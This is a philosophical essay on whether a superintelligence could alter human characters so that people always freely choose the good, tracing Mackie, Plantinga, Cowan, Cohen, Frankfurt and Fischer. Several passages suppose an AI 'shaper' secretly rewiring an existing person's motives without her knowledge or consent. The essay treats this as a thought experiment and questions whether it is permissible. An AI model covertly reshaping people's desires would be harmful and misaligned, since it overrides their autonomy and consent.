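# Whether a superintelligence could reshape humans to freely choose the good

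## What the question is, and the ideas needed to follow it

In *Evil and Omnipotence* (1955), the philosopher J. L. Mackie asked why God, having made people who sometimes freely choose the good, did not make people who always do. Mackie saw no contradiction in this idea, and he concluded that a God who could have made such people but did not could not be both all-powerful and wholly good. A similar question arises about a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. Suppose it could alter people's characters, motives or judgement so that they always chose rightly, though nobody forced any particular choice on them. Would those people be free, and should anyone want this done?

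Others have compared God with a superintelligence. John Danaher, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, began with "sceptical theists", who stress that God knows and can do far more than humans, and infer that an evil that looks pointless to us may have a point. Danaher argued that debates about superintelligent machines involve similar gaps in knowledge and power.

Mackie's God is omnipotent and wholly good by definition, whereas a superintelligence would have limits and might have bad aims. Mackie was testing whether a set of beliefs is consistent, and he expressly denied that the problem was a practical one that a decision or an action could solve. With a superintelligence the problem becomes practical, because the machine, or whoever directs it, would have to decide whether to reshape people.

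### Superintelligence

Definitions of superintelligence differ mainly in how far ahead of humans an AI must be. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, an October 2025 open letter calling for a prohibition on building such systems, uses a demanding definition, under which the AI must be well ahead of every human at essentially every cognitive task. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent*, makes an exception for tasks where no such lead is possible. Noughts and crosses always ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake, so a superintelligence could not beat a careful child at it and would only have to play perfectly. A chess program that beats every grandmaster but cannot plan a holiday falls far short of both definitions.

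American politicians now often use "superintelligence" more loosely. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a September 2026 bill by Sanders and Casar, applies the term to any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks. In the same month, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported that the word typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Mackie's question, when applied to a machine, is about this hypothetical kind. For that question, the system's overall advantage over humans matters less than how well it understands what motivates particular people and how far it can change those motives.

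### The problem of evil and the free will defence

Mackie's question belongs to an old dispute that philosophers call the problem of evil. Most believers in God hold that God is omnipotent and wholly good, and that evil exists. Mackie admitted that these beliefs do not contradict one another on their own. They do once one adds that a good being always eliminates evil as far as it can, and that nothing limits what an omnipotent being can do. A being both good and omnipotent would then eliminate all evil.

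An obvious reply is that a good being may have a reason to let some evil happen. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Problem of Evil* gives the example of a mother who lets someone hurt her infant daughter with a needle. Once we learn that the injection protects the child against polio, we stop blaming the mother. The difficulty is finding a reason that could justify God in the same way.

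The best-known candidate is human freedom. *The Free Will Defence*, published by the American philosopher Alvin Plantinga ten years after Mackie's article, sets out the usual argument. It deals only with moral evil, the evil that results from human choices, such as cruelty, and not with earthquakes. It holds that a world whose free creatures do some evil but more good is more valuable than one whose creatures do right because they can do nothing else. God can create free creatures, but he cannot make them do only what is right, since then they would not be doing it freely. So to make creatures capable of moral good, God also had to make them capable of moral evil, and some of them did it.

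*Mackie on the problem of evil* (Speaks, 2005) separates two claims on which this defence rests. The first is that freedom is so great a good that lacking it would be worse than having all the evils we face. The second is that even God could not create a free being and ensure that it never does evil. The defence needs both claims, because otherwise God should have made either automata or free beings who were guaranteed never to do evil. Mackie's question is an attack on the second claim.

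That claim matters beyond theology because if it is logically impossible to guarantee that free people choose well, then neither God nor a machine can do it. But even if an omnipotent being could do it, a machine might not be able to.

### Determinism and freedom

Whether free people could be guaranteed to choose well depends on what freedom is, and philosophers disagree about that. An ordinary example shows where they disagree. A woman finds a wallet on a bus and hands it to the driver.

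Determinism, on the working definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, is the thesis that given how things are at one time, natural law fixes how they go afterwards. If determinism is true, the state of the world a century before the woman's birth, together with the laws of nature, fixed what she would do with the wallet. This alone does not show that she was unfree. Lumen Learning's *Freedom of the Will* points out that determinism allows only one physically possible future at any moment, and that it takes a further argument to show that free action needs more than one.

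Compatibilists, who hold that a determined act can still be free, reject that further argument. They can call the woman free because nobody forced her and she gave up the wallet because she wanted its owner to have it back. In their view, her freedom is not undermined merely because her upbringing and her brain made her the sort of person who wants such things.

Incompatibilism is the view that a determined act cannot be free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) lays out two arguments for it. The first is that a person acts of her own free will only if she could have done otherwise, and if determinism is true, nobody can ever do otherwise. The second is that she acts of her own free will only if she is the ultimate source of her act, and if determinism is true, the conditions that guaranteed the act were in place before she existed. The arguments are independent,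 because someone might have had real alternatives without being the ultimate source of what she did.

Some incompatibilists conclude that nobody is free. Others believe that people have libertarian freedom, which requires some undetermined choices. (This is unrelated to political libertarianism.) By the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition, the woman on the bus acted freely only if she was free to hand in the wallet and free to keep it, and no earlier causes settled which she did. If the moment before she acted were replayed, with her character and thoughts exactly the same, she might keep it. Plantinga's account is slightly less strict, because a determined act can be free if it grew out of an earlier, undetermined act by the same person. A woman who trained herself to be honest years ago, through choices that could have gone the other way, might hand in the wallet freely even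 though she could no longer do otherwise.

To state the question about a superintelligence, we need a less demanding notion of free choice that both camps can use. A choice is formally free if nobody compels or blocks it and the agent makes it on her own desires and reasons. The woman's choice was formally free, but it would not have been if a policeman had twisted her arm until she let go of the wallet. This is close to how the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes understood freedom, as finding "no stop" in doing what one has the will or inclination to do.

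Formal freedom requires so little that a choice can have it and still fall short of what most people mean by free will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Danielle, who is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. On her sixteenth birthday her father, who doesn't know this, brings home two Labrador puppies, one blond and one black, and tells her to pick up whichever she likes. She happily picks up the black one. Nobody compelled her and she did what she wanted, so her choice was formally free, but the blond puppy was never really available to her.

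The encyclopedia uses Danielle to argue against an old compatibilist account of what "could have done otherwise" means. She is also a small-scale example of what a superintelligence might produce. A person who responded to cruelty and fraud as Danielle does to the blond puppy would never do wrong, and would act cheerfully and under no pressure from anyone.

### Freedom, credit and entitlement

Now suppose a machine altered the woman's character last month, and she hands in the wallet today because of that. Was she free when she did it? Does she deserve credit for it? Was the machine entitled to alter her? People who argue about reshaping human beings often answer one of these questions and assume they have answered the others.

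The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) quotes Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher who answered the questions of freedom and credit together. Reid held that if a person determined his own will, he was free and the act is justly attributed to him, but if another being determined it, the act is that being's alone. Reid may have been right, but freedom and credit are different, and linking them requires an argument. The same entry defines accountability so that a person deserves praise for an act if it goes beyond what others could reasonably expect of her. Someone who pays for her groceries acts as freely as people do in most things, but she earns no praise for it. So a proof that reshaped people were free would not yet show that they deserved credit for their good conduct.

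Most philosophers hold that people deserve praise or blame only for acts that are up to them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a robot that puts a soda can in the recycling bin. Praising the robot would be ridiculous, because its program left it no choice. According to the encyclopedia, Plantinga would say the same of people who could choose among several good options but never a bad one. They would lack what he calls significant freedom, the freedom to choose between a morally right and a morally wrong act, and so would deserve no credit for behaving well.

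Some philosophers think we can rightly call a person kind or cruel even if she could not have acted differently. If they are right, the altered woman may be honest and still deserve no praise for it.

Entitlement concerns what a shaper is permitted to do. A shaper is any agent that deliberately sets another's dispositions, whether God, a doctor or a machine. A man who slips a drug into his irritable neighbour's coffee to make him more patient might leave the neighbour's later choices as free as before, but he would still have wronged him. Conversely, if an alcoholic asks for a drug that makes drink repulsive, a doctor who provides it closes off an option but does nothing wrong.

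### Creating a good person and altering an existing one

Mackie assumes that a good God would have made faultless people if he could, and defenders of free will reply that he could not. Neither side asks whether God would have been entitled to make people this way without permission. One likely reason is that Mackie's God would be creating people from nothing, and people who do not exist yet have no wishes to override.

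Plantinga's restatement of Mackie's challenge makes this plain. For every person who does wrong there is, supposedly, a possible person exactly like him except that he never does, and God could have created the better ones instead. On that picture nobody undergoes improvement; other people exist in our place. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the consequence for a world in which God determines everyone to do right: you and I would not be in it, because creatures without significant freedom would not be the kind of creature we are. (A compatibilist need not accept this, since on that view determined people could be free in every way that matters.)

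Even if Mackie was right that God could have created free and faultless people, it would not follow that a superintelligence would be permitted to turn existing people into them. An existing person can agree to a change or refuse it. She has friends, plans and convictions, some of which might not survive the change, and if it were drastic enough, one could doubt whether she would still be the same person. If she had chosen the change herself, knowing what it would do, that choice might earn her some credit for her conduct afterwards, whereas a person created good has no earlier choices that could earn such credit.

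Children fall somewhere in between. A system that selected embryos or directed a child's upbringing would shape a person's character before that person could consent, though parents already do a good deal of this.

### The means of securing good conduct

Mackie mentions that God might have kept people from doing wrong by making them good in the first place, or by stepping in when they began to will wrongly. Medicine, teaching and ordinary conversation suggest other ways.

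- Giving a character from the start: the shaper creates a person whose dispositions already favour the good.
- Blocking bad choices: the shaper leaves the person's character alone and intervenes only when she is about to choose or do wrong, as an imaginary device called the God Machine does in recent philosophy.
- Changing motives: the shaper strengthens or weakens what a person already wants, for instance with a drug that makes her less aggressive.
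- Improving judgement: the shaper helps a person to notice relevant facts, foresee consequences and reason more carefully about what is right, without touching what she wants.
- Persuading: the shaper talks to the person and offers arguments, evidence or appeals, which she may accept or reject.

Only blocking conflicts directly with formal freedom, because a choice that someone blocks is by definition not formally free. A shaper who used any of the other means could leave every later choice formally free, and Mackie's question becomes hard in those cases.

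## Mackie's argument and the replies to it

According to defenders of free will, God could either make automata that always behave well or make free people and put up with the wrong they do. Mackie replied that God had a third and obviously better option, to make people who act freely and always do right. His argument takes up only a few lines of the 1955 article. With the unstated steps included, it runs as follows.

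1. A person can freely choose the good on one occasion.
2. If there is no contradiction in someone's freely choosing the good once, there is none in that person's doing so every time.
3. So there is no contradiction in everyone's always freely choosing the good.
4. An omnipotent being can bring about anything that involves no contradiction.
5. So an omnipotent God could have made people who always freely choose the good.
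6. A wholly good God who could have made such people would have made them.
7. People often choose wrongly.
8. So no omnipotent and wholly good God made us.

One right choice doesn't rule out another, so step 2 can move from what is possible once to what is possible every time. A woman's honesty on Monday doesn't rule out her honesty on Tuesday, or her neighbour's. The same move would fail for a raffle with one prize, where any ticket can win but they can't all win. Plantinga expected defenders of free will to concede this part of the argument.

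The theologian P. M. Farrell, replying to Mackie in 1958, argued that creatures able to go wrong must sometimes do so, since otherwise they would not really be corruptible. In *Theism and Utopia* (1962), Mackie pointed out that this assumes whatever can be evil must at some time be evil. That assumption is hard to believe, since a glass can be fragile for as long as it exists and never break. Mackie also suspected that anyone who thinks freedom requires some wrong choices must be thinking of freedom as mere randomness.

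### From what is possible to what God can make

Philosophers call a complete way things could have been a possible world. Step 3 is the claim that in at least one possible world everyone freely does right all the time. Step 5 is the claim that God could have made that world the real one. Only step 4 connects them, and Mackie did not argue for it. Pruss (2002), in *A New Free Will Defense*, explicitly states step 4 as the claim that God can bring about any logically possible state of affairs.

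Plantinga showed that step 4 is false as it stands. There could, without contradiction, have been people whom God did not create, but God cannot create people whom he did not create. Defenders of Mackie's argument therefore have to weaken the step to the claim that God can bring about anything that we can consistently describe God as bringing about.

Plantinga distinguishes two readings of the claim that God makes people who always freely do right. On the first, God makes free people and they in fact always do right. This is consistent, but the outcome depends on the people, so even a wholly good God might not get it. On the second, God makes free people and *brings it about* that they always freely do right. This is a contradiction on Plantinga's view of freedom, because people don't act freely if God brings about what they do. Mackie needs the first, consistent reading to reach step 5.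 But in step 6 he blames God for not making such people, which is fair only if God could have ensured the result.

S. A. Grave had made much the same point in 1956. In a passage that Mackie quotes, Grave held that a free choice is one that the same man might have made differently in the same circumstances. If so, nobody could have secretly manipulated him into making it, either at the time or when he first came into being.

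### Mayor Curley's bribe

*A Counterexample to Plantinga's Free Will Defense* (Pruss, 2012) repeats an example of Plantinga's that shows how the reply works. A mayor named Curley Smith has taken a $35,000 bribe to stop opposing a bill. Suppose that God, before creating anyone, wants a world in which Curley gets this offer, is free to take it and turns it down. God can create Curley, make him mayor, ensure that he gets the offer and leave him free, but God cannot determine what Curley would then freely do.

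Suppose Curley would take a bribe if offered one. If God doesn't interfere, Curley takes it. If God makes him refuse, the refusal isn't free. If God prevents the offer, or never creates Curley, then Curley never turns down a bribe. None of these gives God the world he wanted, in which Curley freely refuses, even though that world is possible and God could have had it if Curley were someone who would freely refuse.

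This requires only a small part of the theory of divine foreknowledge. There must be truths about what each possible person would freely do in each situation, and God must know these truths before creating anyone but not make them true. Later writers call a world "feasible" for God if it fits these truths, and a world can be possible without being feasible.

God could try a smaller bribe or a different mayor. But suppose Curley would do at least one wrong thing in any life God gave him that left him free to do wrong. He would then suffer from what Plantinga calls transworld depravity. Davis and Franks (2018) describe it as a malady that means we would go wrong if God tried to create a world in which we were free and always did right. The condition is less severe than its name suggests. Someone can have it even if he would tell only one lie in an otherwise blameless life, and he could still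 have told the truth.

If everyone God could create has it, then God could avoid moral evil only by creating no one with this kind of freedom.

It would be an extraordinary coincidence if every one of the countless people God might have created would do wrong at least once. Plantinga needs this only to be possible, because Mackie set out to prove a contradiction, and one consistent story in which God and evil both exist is enough to defeat such a proof. Adams (1985), in *Plantinga on the Problem of Evil*, quotes Plantinga's remark that the reason the defence ascribes to God "need not be so much as plausible". One can therefore accept the reply and still think it very unlikely that everyone God could have created would do wrong. Some philosophers, including Otte and Pruss, have also questioned whether Plantinga's notion of transworld depravity is coherent.

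### What the reply depends on

Curley's case will not persuade compatibilists. Adams (1973) observed in *Middle Knowledge* that if they are right, God can make a world in which Curley freely accepts the bribe or one in which he freely rejects it. God would only have to give Curley a character that leads him to refuse. Not everyone would then suffer from transworld depravity, and Mackie's step from 3 to 5 would succeed.

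Plantinga answered this in his reply to Antony Flew, a British philosopher who, like Mackie, argued in 1955 that God could have made people who always freely do right. Plantinga thought Flew was misusing the word "free" but offered to accept his usage. The defender of free will could speak instead of "unfettered" actions, which are free in Flew's sense and also undetermined, and claim that a world with both good and evil unfettered actions is better than a world with only good but fettered ones.

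This saves the logic of the defence but makes its claim about value harder to support. Nearly everyone values freedom, but few people have a view on the value of being unfettered in this special sense. A different Curley might refuse the bribe gladly, for his own reasons and with nobody forcing him, even though his character made the refusal certain. The defender has to explain what an undetermined refusal would add, and why that is worth all the bribes that other people take.

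Mackie also objected that the defence succeeds only if God has made people so free that he cannot control their wills, which seems to make God less than omnipotent. But for most of the article, Mackie agreed to define omnipotence as the power to do whatever is logically possible. If making Curley freely refuse is a contradiction, God can be omnipotent and still be unable to do it. On Plantinga's account, God can still overrule Curley at any moment, but Curley would not then be acting freely.

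Almeida (2012), in *The Logical Problem of Evil Regained*, tries to answer the reply without relying on compatibilism. God's predictions cannot be wrong, and a prediction does not cause what it predicts. So if God announced, before creating anyone, that all free creatures would always do right, they would do so and would still be free. Almeida holds that an omnipotent being can always make this announcement. This is doubtful, because if Curley would take the bribe, a God who cannot be mistaken cannot announce that Curley will refuse it. Insisting that God can do so anyway means denying that what Curley would do is independent of God, and Plantinga's whole case depends on that independence. Almeida also argues that God would not have to create a faultless world even with this power, which amounts to rejecting step 6.

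Mackie eventually conceded that the problem of evil does not show the central doctrines of theism to be logically inconsistent. Philosophers have often cited this concession as settling the matter. According to *God and purported logical arguments from evil and suffering*, they have overlooked that Mackie immediately called it another question whether any of this offered a real solution, and that he answered that it did not.

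### Goodness without temptation

Ninian Smart, a British philosopher of religion, raised a different objection in *Omnipotence, Evil and Supermen* (1961). He found Flew and Mackie's argument intuitively unconvincing and wanted to know why. He had doubts about compatibilism but did not rest his case on them. He argued that even if a determined act can be free, it does not follow that God could have made people wholly good.

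His reason was that we call people good because of how they cope with temptations such as fear, greed and anger. A woman is brave, for example, if she goes into a burning house although she is frightened. If humans had never felt fear, nobody would be a coward, but it is hard to see what we could mean by calling anyone brave. If they had no other temptations either, the word "good" would have nothing left to describe. The inhabitants of Mackie's utopia would be harmless, but calling them good would make no sense.

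Flew's answer appeared in 1962. As Smart (1962) summarizes it in *Probably*, God could have left people's temptations and inclinations alone and given everyone more strength of character and a stronger sense of duty to resist them. The woman outside the burning house would be as frightened as before but would always go in. Smart replied that Flew was treating strength of character as a single thing, unconnected with particular dispositions such as courage.

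Smart may be right about that, but it doesn't seem to rescue his objection. Some people feel strong fear and reliably master it, and we call them brave. Flew is asking for more people like them and for the same steadiness in other virtues. Mackie could also have given up the word "good", as Plantinga gave up "freedom". Even if we could not properly call beings without temptations good, they would still never torture or defraud anyone, so a God opposed to evil would have a reason to prefer them.

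Mackie's sharper reply appealed to heaven, which many believers expect to be a world of people who freely do no wrong. In *Theism and Utopia*, quoted in Cohen's *The opposition of omnibenevolence towards evil* (2025), Mackie said that if God is going to bring this utopia about in the end, critics can fairly wonder why he has gone "such a long way round about it". The remark is especially awkward for Smart, because if "good" means nothing when applied to beings without temptations, it may also mean nothing when applied to people in heaven.

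A believer can reply that the process of becoming good has value. *Freedom, Evil and Farrer* reports that John Hick admitted God might have put creatures in a "morally frictionless environment" where nothing ever kept them from acting well. But Hick thought such creatures less valuable than people who build their characters over a life of hard struggle, with real alternatives. Smart claimed that a world of untempted good people makes no sense, whereas Hick claimed only that it would be worth less. Whether the difference in value is large enough to justify the cruelty in this world remains open.

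### Freedom with no wrong options

The dispute so far is about whether God could guarantee that people who are free to do wrong never do it. Some recent critics concede that he could not, and ask why he had to make people free to do wrong at all. John Bishop had earlier made a related argument that, even if freedom has to be undetermined, God could have prevented wrongdoing and still kept something close enough to freedom to be a good substitute.

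Plantinga's defence is about significant freedom, which is narrower than libertarian freedom in general. In *God, Freedom, and Evil* (1977, first published 1974), he ties it to actions that would be wrong to perform and right to refrain from, or the other way round. Curley has this freedom when he decides whether to take the bribe. A man deciding which of two charities to help has only innocent freedom if either choice would be fine, even though nothing determines which one he picks. Innocent freedom is the freedom to choose among acts none of which is wrong or obligatory.

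Cowan (2021), in *Let's Play GOLF! Or, The Free Will Defense Is Dead*, imagines a world whose people only have choices of roughly this kind. (GOLF stands for "good oriented libertarian freedom".) The idea goes back to the British philosopher Peter Geach, who, as Cowan reconstructs him, suggested that God could have made us so that wicked acts never crossed our minds. Cowan thinks this goes too far, because people who know what is right must also have some idea of what is wrong. The people in his world understand what murder is, but they find the thought of committing it repugnant, never want to, and use their freedom to choose between good actions.

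If people could be free while having only good options, transworld depravity would be no obstacle to creating them. Any option they freely chose would be good, so God could create them without any risk that they would go wrong. Plantinga would say that they are incapable of moral good, since a creature capable of moral good must also be capable of moral evil. Cowan answers that Plantinga never argues for this claim. Some of their options may be better than others, and Cowan sees no reason why choosing the better one should not count as doing moral good.

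Two other philosophers have tried to supply the missing argument. A. A. Howsepian held that there are two ways of acting well, doing good things and refraining from evil ones, and that nobody can refrain from what he knows he cannot do. He concluded that people who could never do wrong would perform fewer good acts. Cowan replies that to refrain from an evil act is to see that it is evil and choose against it because one does not want to do evil, which the people he imagines can do. He also doubts that we should measure goodness by counting acts. If we did, a man who always resisted strong desires to do evil would count as better than a man whose virtue made resistance easy.

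Joshua Rasmussen's argument appeals to love. A wife whose husband gives her flowers because she slipped him a love potion has something less valuable than a wife whose husband bought them of his own accord. But the husband under the potion could do nothing else, whereas Cowan's people have several undetermined choices. God does not make them perform any particular act of love. At most he has ensured that they will love him in some way, and Cowan sees nothing wrong with that.

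### Cohen's arithmetic

Cohen concedes even more to Plantinga. He accepts that determined acts are not free, that God may have been unable to create people with significant freedom who never did wrong, and that such freedom may be immensely valuable. He still thinks a wholly good God would have created only innocent people.

Cohen begins with the standard for when God should remove an evil. Plantinga's standard lets an evil stay if removing it would also remove a good that outweighs it. Suppose that Paul has a grazed knee and you are deliriously happy. The graze and the happiness *taken together* are good on balance, and God cannot remove the graze without removing that combination. Plantinga's standard therefore lets the graze stay, although you would be just as happy without it. Plantinga admitted that the example might strike people as a trick. Cohen proposes instead that God should remove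 an evil whenever he can do so without bringing about another at least as bad and without lowering the total value of the world. That lets God give up one good and make up the loss with another.

Suppose that a free right act is worth 2 units if the person could have done wrong instead, and 1 if all the options were innocent. A thousand people with significant freedom who each perform one right act add 2,000 units to the world. Two thousand people with innocent freedom who each perform one free act add the same amount, and none of them can do wrong. Some of the original thousand would probably do wrong and lower their total, so doubling the population would probably more than make up for the lower value of each act.

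Nothing depends on the number 2. If significant freedom were worth a million times as much as innocent freedom, God would need a million times as many innocent people, and an omnipotent creator could supply them. (The trade is open only to someone who is deciding whom to create. A person already alive who lost her significant freedom would get nothing back from the existence of extra people elsewhere.)

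A world with 100 units of pleasure and no pain has the same net total as one with 200 units of pleasure and 100 of pain, so one might ask why God should prefer the world without pain. Cohen replies that most philosophers think there is no best possible world, because for any world God could create there is a better one. God could therefore never finish obeying the instruction "Create a better world", so it cannot guide his choice. "Create a world without evil" can guide it, because no world has less evil than none. A defender of free will can reply that a world without evil is better only if everything else is equal, and in this example the world with pain also has twice the pleasure.

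To block the arithmetic itself, significant freedom must be worth more than any amount of innocent freedom, not just a great deal. Cohen calls one good lexically prior to another if no number of instances of the second, even infinitely many, can outweigh the first. The term comes from dictionary order, in which "azure" comes before "baa" because of its first letter, whatever letters follow. If free acts of duty are lexically prior to innocent free acts, a single honest refusal by a man who could have taken the bribe is worth more than any number of free choices by people with no wrong options. No increase in the innocent population would then make up for losing free acts of duty, and God might have a reason to allow moral evil.

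A gap this large is hard to believe. Cohen asks us to imagine that you give a friend a spare rugby ticket and could not have done anything else. We could make this act free by adding either of two options. One is to give the ticket to nobody, which we stipulate would be wrong. The other is to give it to another friend, which would be just as good. The first option gives you significant freedom and the second gives you innocent freedom, but your friend gets the same ticket either way. Cohen can't see why the chance to do something worse should make the act better at all, let alone infinitely better.

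Richard Swinburne, a British philosopher of religion, thinks that a good act is better when the person could have done wrong instead. On his view, free will is worth more when the options range from the very good to the very wrong. Cohen objects that a virtuous person has no reason to regret being unable to do worse things than she already can. An honest accountant, for example, does not wish she could embezzle larger sums.

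The defender's best argument is probably that what matters is deserving credit for doing right, and that people deserve it only if they could have done wrong. Cohen considers replying that innocent people could earn credit by doing more than they have to, for instance by helping two strangers when helping one would have been acceptable. He then rejects this reply on grounds similar to Plantinga's. For all we know, nobody God could create would ever freely do more than the minimum.

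Cohen instead distinguishes between two kinds of credit, following the philosopher Gary Watson. We can credit an act to someone because it expresses what she stands for, or because she met a demand that she could have failed to meet. Suppose that one day you help Alex when you could have helped Bob, and another day you help Alex when you could have harmed him. You can earn the first kind of credit on both days, but the second kind only on the day when you could have done harm. Cohen grants that the second kind may be worth more, but he thinks it is up to defenders of free will to show that no amount of the first could make up for losing it.

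## Whether a designed character can be a free one

Cowan and Cohen both accept Plantinga's view of freedom for the sake of argument, but most philosophers reject it. In the latest PhilPapers Survey of professional philosophers, from 2020, 1,758 people answered the question about free will. About 59% accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 19% towards libertarian freedom and 11% towards the view that nobody has free will. At departments like those in the 2009 survey, support for compatibilism grew from 59% to 63%.

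If the majority is right, God could have given everyone a character that leads them to do right freely, and Plantinga's reply to Mackie fails as it stands. But the majority can be wrong, and beliefs about freedom may not be independent of beliefs about God. More than half of the theists in the survey were libertarians about free will, compared with just over a tenth of the atheists. The figures don't show which belief came first. Bishop (1993) remarked in *Compatibilism and the Free Will Defence* that many defenders of free will have concluded that they had better be libertarians, and that most of them find the position appealing anyway.

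One case shows where the accounts of freedom disagree. Yesterday a developer left an envelope of cash on the desk of an official who issues building permits, and she took it, as she had taken others. Overnight a shaper altered her without her noticing. Today the developer leaves another envelope, but she sees no reason to take it and hands it back. Nobody is threatening her, and if asked she would say that she doesn't want the money. Her refusal is formally free. Suppose also that the alteration, together with the laws of nature, made it certain that she would refuse.

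### If she had wanted the money

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume understood liberty as a power to act or not act, according to what one wills. On this view the official refuses the envelope freely, because she would have taken it had she wanted to. It was within reach and nobody was holding her back.

Under Flew's similar condition, which Plantinga quotes, a person could have helped doing something if he would have been able to do otherwise had he chosen to, and if someone with his strength, intelligence and knowledge had alternatives in that situation. Flew defended this by appealing to the ordinary use of the word "free". *On Flew's Compatibilism and His Objections to Theistic Libertarianism* (Gundogdu, 2015) retells his example of Murdo, who asks Mairi to marry him under no pressure from anyone. We would naturally say that Murdo acted of his own free will, even if his friends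 had predicted the proposal. Even if he would not have proposed had his endocrine glands been in a different condition, we wouldn't say that his glands had decided to get married. The glands are part of Murdo, and for Flew only pressure from other people counts as compulsion.

The official passes this test. The shaper acted on her from outside, but the causes of her refusal are now in her own brain, much as Murdo's were in his glands. Flew's standard is easy to meet, since he held that even a bank manager who opens the safe at gunpoint makes a choice and could have done otherwise, unlike a man thrown out of a window.

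It is probably too generous. Danielle, who cannot want to touch a blond dog, would also have picked up the blond puppy if she had wanted to. Knowing what the official would do if she wanted the money doesn't tell us whether she could come to want it. Ordinary usage doesn't help much either. Murdo is a clear case of freedom partly because we assume he grew up in the usual way, and nobody learned the word "free" from examples of people who had been altered overnight.

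Plantinga found it "altogether paradoxical" that a person whose every act is determined might sometimes act freely, but he thought his disagreement with Flew was merely verbal, so he could let Flew keep the word "free". It is verbal in that the two could agree on every fact about the official's brain and conduct and still disagree about whether to call her free. But people normally think a free act can earn praise or blame, so conceding the word to Flew doesn't settle whether she deserves credit.

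### Wanting to be honest

In 1971 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed a compatibilist account that sets stricter conditions for free will than Hume's and Flew's accounts. As Sider explains in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, a first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a person's will is the desire that produces action. A second-order volition is a desire for a particular desire to be one's will. On Frankfurt's account, someone's will is free when the desire that moves him is the one he wants to be moved by. An addict who hates his craving but gives in to it lacks this freedom. So does a "wanton", Frankfurt's name for a creature that doesn't care which of its desires wins.

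If the official was already ashamed of taking bribes and wished she could stop, the alteration resembles an overnight cure for addiction, and it makes her freer. But if she was content to be corrupt and thought her honest colleagues were fools, a shaper who changed only her first-order desires would leave her refusing bribes and despising herself for it. On Frankfurt's account, her will would then not be free.

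A competent shaper would avoid this by also changing her opinion of honesty. She would then refuse the money and be glad to be someone who refuses it, and her will would be free. This is hard to accept because it means a more thorough alteration can leave her freer than a partial one. Frankfurt saw part of this difficulty when he noted that a person may feel unfree on realising that his will matches his wishes by luck and not through his own doing. The official doesn't feel this way, but only because she doesn't know what happened.

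### Whether she needs an alternative

Many incompatibilists hold that the official refuses freely only if she could still have taken the envelope, given exactly the same past and laws of nature. She fails this test because the alteration made her refusal certain.

The shaper could leave the official a small chance of taking a bribe, but would then lose the guarantee that she always chooses the good, which is what Mackie asked for. If she has a one-in-a-thousand chance of accepting any given bribe, the probability that she refuses a thousand in a row is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If a million officials like her were each offered one bribe, about a thousand would probably accept.

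Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, had already attacked the principle that a person is responsible for what he did only if he could have done otherwise, which almost everyone in the debate accepted. He first imagined a man named Jones who decides to do something for his own reasons and is then threatened with a terrible penalty unless he does it. Jones would have given in to the threat, but he acts on his earlier decision, and the threat plays no part. A critic could object that Jones was still able to defy the threat and take the penalty, so Frankfurt replaced the threat with something Jones couldn't defy.

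In the new version, Black wants Jones to refuse a bribe but prefers to keep this hidden, so he waits. If he sees that Jones is about to decide to accept, Black will make him decide to refuse, perhaps with a potion or by working directly on his brain. Jones refuses for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems to deserve just as much praise as he would if Black had never existed.

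Black has to know in advance what Jones will decide. Frankfurt suggests in a footnote that Jones's face might always twitch before he decides one way and never before he decides the other. Critics have focused on this sign. According to *Rescuing Frankfurt-style cases*, David Widerker and Robert Kane are among those who consider the thought experiment fundamentally flawed.

Suppose Jones always twitches before deciding to accept, and today he does not. If the lack of a twitch guarantees that he will refuse, something before the decision has settled it, and a libertarian will not agree that he is responsible. If it does not guarantee this, Jones can still decide to accept after Black has relaxed, so he has an alternative. In a footnote, Frankfurt allows that whatever leads up to the twitch may be undetermined. But then Jones could at least have twitched, and it is doubtful whether an involuntary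 twitch is the kind of alternative that could make anyone responsible.

*Rescuing Frankfurt-style cases* offers a new example designed to avoid this objection. Such an example could do without the sign. Black starts a process in Jones's brain that will produce a refusal at noon unless Jones refuses by himself at that moment. Black then doesn't need to predict what Jones will do, and Jones's own decision can be undetermined. This seems to meet the objection, provided Black's process and Jones's own deliberation could run in one brain without interfering.

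Even if Frankfurt is right that Jones is responsible for what he does, the official may not be responsible for what she does. In *Responsibility and Control* (1982), John Martin Fischer pointed out that an incompatibilist can agree that responsibility doesn't require the ability to do otherwise and still hold that determinism rules out responsibility. Black takes away Jones's alternatives without contributing to what Jones does, whereas the shaper took away the official's alternatives by producing the motives she acts on. One can therefore praise Jones and refuse to praise the official.

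### Responding to reasons

Fischer later developed a compatibilist account of moral responsibility with Mark Ravizza, based on how an act actually came about rather than on what else the person could have done. They think responsibility requires "guidance control", which a person has when her act comes from a mechanism, such as ordinary deliberation, that responds to reasons and is her own.

The mechanism responds to reasons only if, when it operates, she recognises reasons in a pattern that others can understand, including some moral reasons. There must also be at least one possible situation in which she has sufficient reason to do otherwise and the same mechanism leads her to do otherwise for that reason. The mechanism is her own if she has taken responsibility for it. She does this by coming to see herself, on good evidence, as someone whose choices affect the world and whom others may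 fairly praise or blame for the actions it produces.

If the official would take a bribe to stop kidnappers from killing her son, her deliberation responds to reasons. If she would refuse even then, the shaper has given her something closer to a compulsion than to honesty. She sees no reason to take today's bribe, but that may be because there is no good one. A careful shaper would leave her able to recognise a good reason if one arose.

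Ownership is harder to establish. Over many years she took responsibility for the way she used to deliberate, and she doesn't know that someone has replaced part of it. Fischer and Ravizza would say that a secretly implanted mechanism isn't hers, so she isn't responsible for today's refusal, though she might become responsible for later ones if she learned about the alteration and accepted her new motives. Their answer depends on what counts as a new mechanism. If the shaper removed only a craving for money, one could argue that she still deliberates in the same way but with different desires to consider.

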